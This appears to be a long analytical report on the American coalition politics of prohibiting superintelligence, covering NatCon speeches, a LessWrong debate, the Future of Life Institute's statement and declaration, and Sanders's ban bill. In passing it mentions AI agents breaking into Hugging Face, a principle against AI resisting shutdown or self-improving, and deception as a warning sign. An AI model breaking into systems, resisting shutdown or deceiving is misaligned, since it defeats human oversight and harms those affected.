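Verification matters because a frightened government can still suspect its rival of cheating. For a government that puts p at one half, stopping remains the better choice as long as q, the probability that the rival is racing in secret, is below two-thirds, so fairly crude inspections would be enough. If it puts p at 30 per cent, q has to be below about 22 per cent, and it would need much better inspections. Inspectors would also have to know what to look for, but each country will want to keep the most capable AI it considers safe, and nobody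 can say exactly how capable an AI can be before it becomes dangerous.

Miller seems less certain than he sounded that superintelligence would lead to disaster. He asked for aggressive enforcement, which would be unnecessary if nobody were tempted to cheat.

Miller's decision to argue from the best case creates a larger problem, because in that case a superintelligence obeys its makers and the race has a winner. Miller could reply that an obedient machine would still ruin American education, work, marriage and religion, making victory worthless to a conservative. But the Chinese Communist Party might welcome a tutor that gives its makers "total educational and ideological control over future generations". Miller suggested telling Xi Jinping that the party would lose power to an "ASI-emperor", meaning an artificial superintelligence. This returned to loss of control, the argument he had set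 aside because audiences found it remote.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute had already attacked the opposite strategy, which Dario Amodei and the RAND Corporation call an "entente". Its supporters hope democracies can gain a lead in AI large enough to be permanent. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that this strategy is against American national security interests, regardless of its ethics. In the version titled *The Hopium Wars*, he says that a Western race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. In terms of the tables, racing raises p, which strengthens the case for stopping if each side can trust the other but doesn't create that trust.

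### Hawley, Bovard, Toscano and Bannon

A few hours after his talk, Miller took the microphone at another session and confronted a panellist, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Sankar had just compared technology founders with the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He said its leaders wanted mass unemployment and planned a form of communism based on guaranteed incomes.

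Sankar agreed that Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in artificial general intelligence, nearly the same phrase Miller had used. But he said that AI could not be undone and that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future". He sees AI as a tool for enterprising Americans. If he is right, conservatives can use the industry's products without accepting its beliefs, which is probably the most comfortable position for a Republican official.

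Nguyen found almost nobody who agreed with him. Nearly half of the panels dealt explicitly with technology, and the concerns ranged from children's attention spans to the defence of Christianity. Earlier NatCon conferences had also debated technology, but mostly censorship and economic concentration, according to The Daily Signal.

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute said in the first speech that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservative". According to The Argument, she also compared right-wing technology figures with the serpent in the Garden of Eden, and moments later said that conservatives should want all of them in the coalition, since "politics is about addition". She called short-term alliances necessary but didn't want to be naive about them. Yoram Hazony, the conference's main organiser, defended Trump's partnership with the "tech bros" by saying that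 you can't win elections without a coalition, even with people you dislike. Miller had come to seek the same kind of coalition on behalf of people who fear superintelligence.

Josh Hawley spoke on 4 September and began his prepared remarks with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who seeks eternal life. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) quotes him as saying that transhumanists want to replace "the common" with something else, "which means replacing common people". Hawley's main concern was class. UnHerd (2025) reports his warning that machines would push aside truckers, cashiers and junior professionals while "tech barons" grew richer, leaving the country with "a new kind of caste system". A government could prevent much of this with taxes and labour law, and the problem would be serious even if AI never got much better than it is now.

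The speech's premise was that America is "founded on the idea of the common man", according to *ICYMI* (2025) from Senator Hawley's office. Sam Altman spent part of the same day at the White House, thanking Trump for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation", according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*.

The American Conservative had given Nate Soares a sympathetic hearing, but it published a critic of Hawley and Bovard who called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and said that conservatives had been looking for an ideological enemy since communism collapsed. The criticism is fair to the extent that few voters have met a transhumanist. But it doesn't answer Hawley's point about truckers, who could lose their jobs to a company that has no interest in transhumanism.

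Michael Toscano, who runs the Family First Technology Initiative, addressed the race with China more directly than Hawley. He said the government is telling Americans they must "part ways with everything" to beat China, even the hope of a better life for their children. Unlike Miller's argument about a cliff, Toscano's complaint still makes sense if America can win and keep control of its machines, because he thinks winning requires too much sacrifice.

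He also proposed an alliance with labour unions, which conservatives had long treated as opponents. He said the right should learn from unions because they "have a long history of confronting technological change", and that Trump would rank among the greatest presidents if he brought unions and conservatives together. Hawley has since tried something similar. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that he attacked the AI giants, including Amazon, at the Teamsters' closed convention in June 2026 and promoted his Faster Labor Contracts Act. The Teamsters' president had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier. So far the alliance has been about wages and contracts, and a union might well accept more capable AI in return for a good agreement on jobs.

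Hawley told Republicans at a gala in 2026 that they could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", meaning the party of workers, families and small towns. He said the country would keep or break that covenant over AI. American Compass, a conservative group, published his remarks.

In his closing speech at NatCon, Steve Bannon granted that AI could have "tremendous upsides" but said the country was "looking into a bottomless pit" that nobody understood, a warning that could have come from a talk by Soares. He then mocked Silicon Valley's engineers as people "on the spectrum" with doubtful loyalty to the United States. The crowd burst into applause, Nguyen reports, after he said he didn't want them "making decisions for the American people".

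### The dispute on LessWrong

On 8 September 2025, Remmelt (2025) posted excerpts on LessWrong from Nguyen's report, and rationalists argued about Miller in a long thread. Miller complained that people who prided themselves on being open-minded were judging a talk they hadn't seen, and he published the full text on 11 September.

One commenter asked, "Do we need to ally with these people?" Another said yes, citing the United States' alliance with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and added that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world "you hold your nose and shake their hand". Someone doubted that conservatives would support technical safety research, the welfare of AI systems or most of the community's other projects. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that hardly any of those things mattered "compared to just not building AGI". Someone else said they would welcome people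 who wanted to stop AGI "for whatever reason", since allies don't have to agree about everything.

Others accepted the alliance but wanted to offer the left the same one. One pointed out that opposition to chemical and biological weapons had never been confined to one party, and hoped that AI safety could also remain nonpartisan.

The sceptic asked what the two sides would be allied on. A supporter of the alliance listed a dozen grievances from Nguyen's report, including unemployment, censorship of conservatives, addictive social media, sexualised chatbots and insults to Christianity. The sceptic answered that almost none of them concerned safety, and that the two that might, resisting the arms race with China and using antitrust law against Silicon Valley, already had support in both parties, with more among Democrats. The sceptic thought national conservatives could at best break ties in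 individual fights, such as the one over the moratorium.

But breaking ties can matter a great deal. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July, but only after four Republicans had publicly opposed it, enough to defeat it if every Democrat did too. The states kept their power to pass safety laws like California's. The sceptic's point about foreign policy was stronger. Controls on superintelligence would have to cover China, but some nationalists want the United States to leave the United Nations. Miller had asked his audience for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut it off from American AI.

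A user called dr_s made the most pessimistic case, arguing that a movement loyal to Trump has "a single point of failure" and would largely drop the issue if he came out in favor of AI. dr_s would have trusted the Catholic Church much more, on the grounds that its concern for human dignity doesn't depend on who is president.

The events of 2025 don't fit this prediction well. Trump had already embraced AI by the time of the conference, backing the Stargate data-centre project, but Bannon, Hawley and Bovard still attacked the industry. Republican officials have been less willing to defy Trump. In February 2026 Utah's senate let a safety bill die after the White House objected. The prediction dr_s made may therefore hold for legislators but not for broadcasters, who don't depend on the president to stay on the air.

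dr_s also thought that many of the complaints came down to AI models disagreeing with conservatives. A company could fix that by building a model that "preaches reactionary gospel", and most of the anger would go away while the danger remained. Dean Ball's account of Musk's chatbot, Grok, bears this out in part. He told Nguyen that social conservatives who used a language model would have chosen Grok, "because they trusted Grok". They turned against Musk when the company added a feature for generating pornography. Friendly politics had been enough to win them over, then, but not enough to keep them. Blaze Media treats the argument over "woke" and "based" models as one front in a larger struggle over whether a few people or many will hold power, and a right-wing chatbot from a giant company would not settle that.

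Miller replied by asking how many Trump supporters dr_s had actually talked to about AI safety. dr_s admitted to relying on the quotations in Nguyen's report and on the movement's past behaviour. Miller's challenge was reasonable, but his own sample came from a conference for intellectuals and government staff. Another user, ChristianKl, observed that Miller was a poor guide to Trump's supporters because he already belonged to the AI safety community. Miller blamed the community for having so few conservatives. He said its members shun people on the right, and he doubted that Anthropic would be pleased to hire an open Trump supporter for its safety team, however able.

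Later in the thread, Habryka accused Miller of routinely posting insults on Twitter and of calling for violence. Charlie Kirk, the founder of Turning Point USA, had just been shot dead, and Miller replied that "overly aggressive" described Kirk's killer, not someone who writes strong words. He said he had never called for violence in some 80,000 posts. Habryka searched for a few minutes, found nothing that was clearly a call for violence, and apologised in case he had been wrong, but he stood by the rest of his criticism. Their quarrel stems from the strategy in the speech, since Miller wants developers to become outcasts, while LessWrong's rules exist to keep people who disagree talking to each other.

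Kaj Sotala, another member of the site, had expected to like the published speech and approved of speaking to conservatives in terms they value. But he objected that Miller was "demonizing anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community itself". In the passage on religion, Miller had said superintelligence would be "the new prophet, savior, and god" for rationalists, as well as for technology investors and "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the researchers who had done the most to understand the danger.

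Miller replied that he saw "zero prospect" of technical safety work slowing AI down. He thinks much of it is "safety-washing" that lets AI companies look responsible while they push ahead, and that many rationalists are naive about this. The charge has some basis, since the companies building the most powerful systems employ safety researchers, which helps their reputation. But it doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a rationalist who wants what Miller wants.

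When a reader pressed him on this, Miller said he considered himself a rationalist in many ways and had only described an overlap between the groups, not accused all rationalists of evil. The reader was still baffled, because most of the NatCon audience had probably never heard of rationalists and Miller would have lost nothing by leaving the word out. Another commenter drafted a substitute passage telling the audience that even many liberals now fear "a faux god that they cannot control".

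## The Statement on Superintelligence and the coalition behind it

On 22 October 2025, six weeks after the quarrel on LessWrong about working with national conservatives, the Future of Life Institute published a statement signed by both Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that companies will develop it safely and keep it under control. The institute's press release is now dated 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) on the day of the launch.

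The whole demand is 30 words long, so people with little in common could easily sign it, but it would give a legislature very little to work with.

### What the wording leaves open

In a preamble, the Future of Life Institute gives its reasons, including the loss of jobs, freedom, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible extinction. People who worry only about jobs can therefore sign alongside people who expect human extinction. The institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion is common knowledge when people know that others hold it and that those others know this too. Without that knowledge, a senator who fears superintelligence may not say so publicly.

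The organisers did not say who would decide whether a "broad" scientific consensus exists. Yann LeCun already thinks the warnings are overblown, and Eliezer Yudkowsky may never be satisfied. The answer depends largely on how many dissenters such a consensus can include and whether scientists employed by AI companies count. The condition that development "will be done" safely also requires more than a safe method, since a scientist could believe one exists and still expect a hurried company to skip it. Public support is no easier to establish, because a referendum and a vote in Congress might give different results, and people in other countries would have to live with the same superintelligence whatever Americans decided.

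Superintelligence is hard to recognise in time, because a prohibition on development has to apply before the system exists. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin, in the press release, requires only "most" cognitive tasks. Neither definition helps an inspector looking at a half-trained model, since even its developers may not know what it will be able to do. A law would probably need a substitute that officials can measure in advance, such as the 10^26 computing operations in the FRONTIER Act. One signatory, commenting on the blog post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, wanted to prohibit human-level AI too, arguing that anyone who had it could reach superintelligence by adding hardware. The organisers also did not specify penalties, inspectors or which countries would have to join.

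These gaps allowed people to sign for incompatible reasons. In the release, Yoshua Bengio discusses how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and Johnnie Moore calls it immoral. Bengio might want to build a superintelligence if engineers ever proved it safe, but Moore might still object. Daron Acemoglu signed too, although he thinks talk of superintelligence works as marketing. His position is consistent because several of the preamble's reasons are economic or political, so he doesn't have to believe that extinction is near.

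### Stuart Russell's reading

Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, says in the release that the statement is "not a ban" in the usual sense, only a proposal to "require adequate safety measures". He is right that the prohibition could end. Governments similarly prohibit companies from selling a drug until trials show that it is acceptably safe, and people don't call this a ban on drugs.

But a drug company may develop and test its product before approval, while the signatories want to prohibit development itself. Russell's description also leaves out the public. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but most people still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain, and it would no longer be about safety measures. The organisers use the word "ban", which Russell avoids. Max Tegmark says in the same release that experts "want to ban it", and the institute's newsletter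 was headed *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. "Conditional ban" would be a fair description of the text.

### Who signed

Reported signatory counts differ mostly because the total rose quickly. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 on launch day, and The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reported more than 2,000. That evening the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000. Turning Point USA soon reported 29,000, and the text of the institute's October newsletter gave "almost 65,000", though its headline gave a different figure. By late July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. About nine-tenths of the signatures came in the first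 weeks, when the famous signatories were in the news.

Those names matter more than the total because anyone can sign a web page. The scientists include Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. The number of Nobel laureates is five in Hardin's release and eight in the newsletter. Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Steve Wozniak of Apple, Richard Branson of Virgin and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. The entertainers include Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes and will.i.am. Prince Harry and Meghan also signed and got most of the headlines. Moore, Walter Kim and the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti represented religious opinion.

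Most of the prominent politicians who signed the statement had already left office, including seven former members of Congress and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. They risked less by signing than a serving Republican, who would have to explain the decision to Trump.

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, according to the newsletter. The institute's lists of notable signatories do not include Sam Altman, Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis, who all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement about extinction. The new statement would stop their companies from building superintelligence, which several say is their goal.

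### The critics and the replies

The White House was hostile to such warnings even before the launch. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* recalls that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. (Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute gives money to its publisher.)

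Dean Ball made a more careful objection, which *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* summarises from a supporter's point of view. Ball called the statement counterproductive and said that any version detailed enough to be a policy "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that if governments don't coordinate, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. If they coordinate well enough to stop everyone, they will have created a global body with almost unlimited power, which he thinks is worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

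Krishnan's complaint is the weaker of the two, because he has also said that he doesn't expect even human-level AI any time soon. If he is right, a prohibition on superintelligence would stop hardly anything for years. This wouldn't reassure a company that expects to build superintelligence sooner.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can declare a shared value first and work out a plan afterwards. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. Ball's argument is stronger. A factory inspector can see a child at a loom, and a country that protects its own children gains nearly all the benefit even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a country's laws won't protect it if a neighbour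 builds an uncontrollable superintelligence.

But there are alternatives to Ball's two outcomes. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty and inspected each other's arsenals without handing unchecked power to a world authority. An agreement about AI might be harder to verify, for the reasons Geoffrey Miller passed over in his NatCon speech. It would also need more members, but it would still fall well short of world government.

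Ball objected mainly to the idea of waiting "until proven safe". He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that the organisers added the conditions to win over people like Ball. The condition does create a real difficulty, because scientists would need to do a lot of research before they could agree that superintelligence is safe, some of it on systems approaching that level, and the prohibition might forbid those experiments. But a permanent ban would also forbid them and would need the same inspectors, so it is hard to believe that Ball would have stayed silent about one.

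### New Orleans and the Pro-Human Declaration

The institute then tried to get a wider group to agree on much more than one sentence. It invited about 90 people to a closed meeting at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January 2026. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) places it in early January, and *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) places it in January 2025, a year too early.

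The guests Tegmark invited included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and the progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Nguyen reports that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Tegmark had tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Joe Allen, by then a senior fellow at the advocacy group Humans First, attended both meetings. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union leader whom Ted Cruz had blamed for the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws, couldn't attend but helped with the drafting.

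The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the institute drew up 23 principles for AI research at Asilomar in California, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis were among those who endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that leaving the companies out this time was "a very deliberate design choice", because their money and size tend to let them dominate any meeting they attend.

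Of those present, 94 per cent approved even the least popular item. Allen was surprised by how quickly people agreed, but the organisers had chosen the guests and excluded the most likely opponents. Most of the principles would also require no sacrifice from a union or a church.

On 4 March the institute published the result, 33 principles under five themes. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the themes as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. The drafters ask for off-switches, an end to AI monopolies and government bailouts, and testing of chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts. They would also deny legal personhood to AI systems and create criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic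 harm.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts its clause on superintelligence under keeping humans in charge. The clause repeats the two conditions of October 2025 with a small change, requiring scientists to agree that development "can be done" safely instead of "will be done" safely. Read literally, the new version would let a reckless company go ahead once more careful rivals had shown that a safe method existed. This is probably unintended, and another principle, which says AI systems must not "autonomously self-improve" or resist shutdown, would restrict such a company anyway. That principle might also take effect sooner, since a regulator could apply it to a system long before anyone called it a superintelligence.

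Some of the principles can conflict. Breaking up AI monopolies would please both Bannon and the progressives, but it could also leave more companies racing to build superintelligence and give inspectors more companies to watch. People who fear loss of control more than corporate power might prefer two or three large laboratories, which a government could shut down more easily.

Endorsing the Declaration doesn't commit anyone to the prohibition, because the signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The clearest reservation on the left came from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the country's largest union federation. It endorsed the five themes but published its own statement, asking that work be "central to any policy debate around AI" and that nobody treat the adoption of AI as inevitable. The statement listed eight policies, including collective bargaining,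 copyright protection and worker training, but none on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, although the Future of Life Institute at first told Nguyen that it had.

More than 100 individuals endorsed the Declaration at its launch, including Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. By July 2026 its website listed 908 people and 313 organisations. One of the four names at the top was Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI business, although the organisers had kept the AI industry from writing the text.

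Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America and went to New Orleans, told Nguyen that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the Declaration from the left or the right. This was a reasonable forecast about voters, but it was badly wrong about the White House.

### "Protect What's Human"

The institute also launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million, and by March it was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Hardin. All five states were due to elect a senator that November. As a tax-exempt charity, the institute cannot campaign for or against candidates, so it could only try to make voters care about AI and hope that candidates responded.

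The AI industry's political funds had pledges worth 25 times as much, $200 million, and may attack candidates by name. Weingarten wanted to counter that money with a broad alliance. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that unions, churches and a few conservatives together would make them nervous. Her argument is sound when the allies want a lawmaker to vote the same way, as they did on the moratorium, but they had not yet had to choose a bill on superintelligence.

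### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September 2026, nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower AI development the previous weekend. Trump responded the day before the assembly with a post that called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes the post.

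Sanders spoke first and Bannon directly after him. The other speakers included Marsha Blackburn, the Texas Republican Chip Roy, Weingarten, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. Sanders and Bannon attacked the companies' power in nearly the same words, though their proposals were much further apart. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders has long talked about "AI oligarchs" and that Bannon told the room Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

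| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | A permanent ban | Signed the conditional prohibition of 2025 |
| **Other advanced AI** | An immediate pause until safety rules exist | Slower development and a national regulator |
| **Who should act** | Congress | The president, by executive action |
| **China** | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | No chips or technology, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |
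| **Companies that ask for safety rules** | They admit they are losing control, so the law must stop them | They want to use a crisis to create a cartel |

Bannon and Sanders disagree most about China. Bannon wants the United States to "quarantine" its AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before it regulates anything at home. Sanders compares the two countries to drivers racing towards a cliff, and says both have to brake. The two policies overlap a little, because a government can restrict exports to a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. The bill Sanders introduced the following week also includes export controls. But a treaty needs inspectors, and a government that had just expelled every Chinese researcher from its laboratories would find it hard to let Chinese inspectors in.

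Bannon and Sanders also disagree about which branch of government should act. "This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," Bannon said. A president can act faster than Congress, but an executive order can't create new crimes, and the next president can cancel it. The president Bannon was relying on had also called the danger a hoax the day before. Sanders's plan depends on Congress, which he described as "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had just told CNN that companies should police their own safety and that hasty regulation would lose the race to China.

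Sanders treats the companies' warnings as evidence, reasoning that if the people in charge admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Bannon sees the warnings as a trick, and accuses the same people of both covering up the danger and exploiting it to build "a moat, a cartel". Both charges could be true of different companies. But if Bannon believes that safety rules protect the largest firms from competition, he has a reason to oppose the licensing system that Sanders wants, even though he asked for a regulator himself. He told the audience "We're not doomers", which fits the impression his own programme gives that he fears the owners of AI more than the technology.

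### The bill and the next Congress

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill supplies most of the details missing from the October 2025 statement. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would enforce the ban and approve other advanced systems before release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The ban has no end date, so Congress would have to change the law to lift it, even if there were broad scientific consensus and overwhelming public support.

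The sponsors had trouble defining superintelligence. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that some chatbots already do this. The press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, narrows this to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both texts also cover any system able to disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities. This test is closer to what AI-safety advocates fear, but officials would need a safe way to find out whether a system met it. The sponsors partly solve this problem by also banning capabilities that serve as warning signs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive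 humans and modify the system's own functions.

The bill's detail lost its sponsors support that a 30-word statement might have kept. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Some people inside the industry did endorse the ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

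Trump had already told the United Nations on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. If officials follow the order, federal documents will use the same term for existing AI, such as spam filters, and for the technology that Sanders wants to ban.

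Sanders and Casar wanted their party to make the bill a priority if it won Congress, and in November the party won both chambers. But if the bill doesn't pass before the old Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and they will have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. Legislators negotiated more actively that autumn over the FRONTIER Act, in which Lori Trahan sought disclosure and audits. The coalition's list seems to have stopped growing, since the Declaration's website gave the same totals in November as in July, although the institute may not have updated the page.

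## Humans First and the charge that donors made the movement

The Future of Life Institute chose the guests in New Orleans and paid for the advertisements that followed, and some opponents of AI regulation believe that donors created the whole movement in this way. David Sacks made the broadest version of this charge in November 2025, when he was still the White House AI czar. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires linked to effective altruism had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Humans First seems to be the strongest example in support of his charge. Staff of an AI-safety organisation founded it in January 2026, and by April a well-known Trump supporter was running it.

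### Sacks's billion dollars

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave by far the most. Her total includes money for studying the risk from AI as well as for warning people about it. Open Philanthropy has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, so the donors must have spent much less than $1 billion on persuasion.

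Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. The percentages match a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, published in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The survey doesn't support his claim, because similarly few people in Canada (40 per cent) and the Netherlands (36 per cent) saw more benefit than harm, although the campaigns he complained about mostly addressed Americans.

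Ipsos had also asked the question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The figures then were 78 per cent in China and 35 per cent in the United States. The gap was 43 points before the open letters of 2023 and 44 points after them, and Americans became slightly more favourable to AI over that period. Sacks could answer that opinion improved faster in Germany and France over the same years, and that Americans might have warmed to AI just as quickly if nobody had been warning them. But that difference in improvement is only about six points, much smaller than the 44-point gap he was trying to explain.

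The public's main worries also differ from the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear "cheating, bias, job loss" more than extinction. If the donors had manufactured public opinion, one would expect more people to share their main fear, extinction.

Sacks's defenders can reply that the donors have also paid for reporting on everyday harms. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and other newsrooms. The center's money comes from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two other funders close to effective altruism. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and they have written about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating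 and the energy that data centres use. Open Philanthropy also gave $1 million to The Argument, which later covered the NatCon conference. The Tarbell Center says that donors have no say over what its fellows write, and the Examiner found that some fellows had also written favourable stories about AI. Sixteen reporters could hardly have changed national opinion, though they may have influenced which stories editors noticed.

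The donors' influence is easier to find in policy. Proposals such as audits of models trained with more than 10^26 operations come from specialists rather than from voters who dislike AI. Effective altruist donors support many of these specialists, including fellows whom the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed in think tanks and government offices. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had said that donors supplied policies to an already uneasy public. Open Philanthropy would probably have accepted much of that, since it told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks. As Adelstein pointed out, the source of the money doesn't settle whether the risks are real.

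### From the Center for AI Safety to Amy Kremer

By May 2025, Joe Allen was summing up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First". He wanted to unite *War Room*'s audience with disaffected liberals and anyone else who distrusted official accounts, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. That year Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction. Allen says they began discussing a new group in the summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California. The Center "incubated" the group, as NBC put it, and lent it money that it was supposed to repay from donations.

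Allen didn't share the Center's view of the danger. He told Transformer he had never been convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin, and he thinks "doomers" exaggerate. But he found their warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on. He evidently wasn't just speaking for someone else, but an organiser who recruits people with a warning he thinks is exaggerated owes them an explanation, whoever funds him.

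Humans First began as a nonpartisan group with one coalition on the left and one on the right. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left coalition. People at the Center for AI Safety asked for suggestions for the right, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed Amy Kremer, whom he knew from the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had organised some of its earliest rallies and its national bus tours. She was also among the first to promote the false claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, and she later founded Women for Trump. She helped to get the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, but took no part in the riot. Steinhauser recruited her because she could gather large crowds of ordinary people who were angry at the wealthy.

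A Spitfire News reporter went to one of the group's first town halls, in a Manhattan church in March. More than fifty people came, and most seemed liberal. The three organisers who spoke all had left-wing backgrounds, while Allen sat in a back corner. An engineering student was worried about entry-level jobs, and a therapist was worried about patients who ask chatbots for advice. The organisers also said that AI might surpass human intelligence and kill everyone, and they promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies. One of these was Anthropic, the company that conservative critics most often connect with effective altruism. When the reporter asked who funded Humans First, an organiser said that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it.

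The meeting also showed how hard it would be to keep both sides together. Nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if they feared mass surveillance, but the group was supporting Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which would require a parent's permission before a child could use a companion chatbot. Companies might have to check every user's age to enforce that rule. Allen told Spitfire News, in stronger language, that this objection was nonsense.

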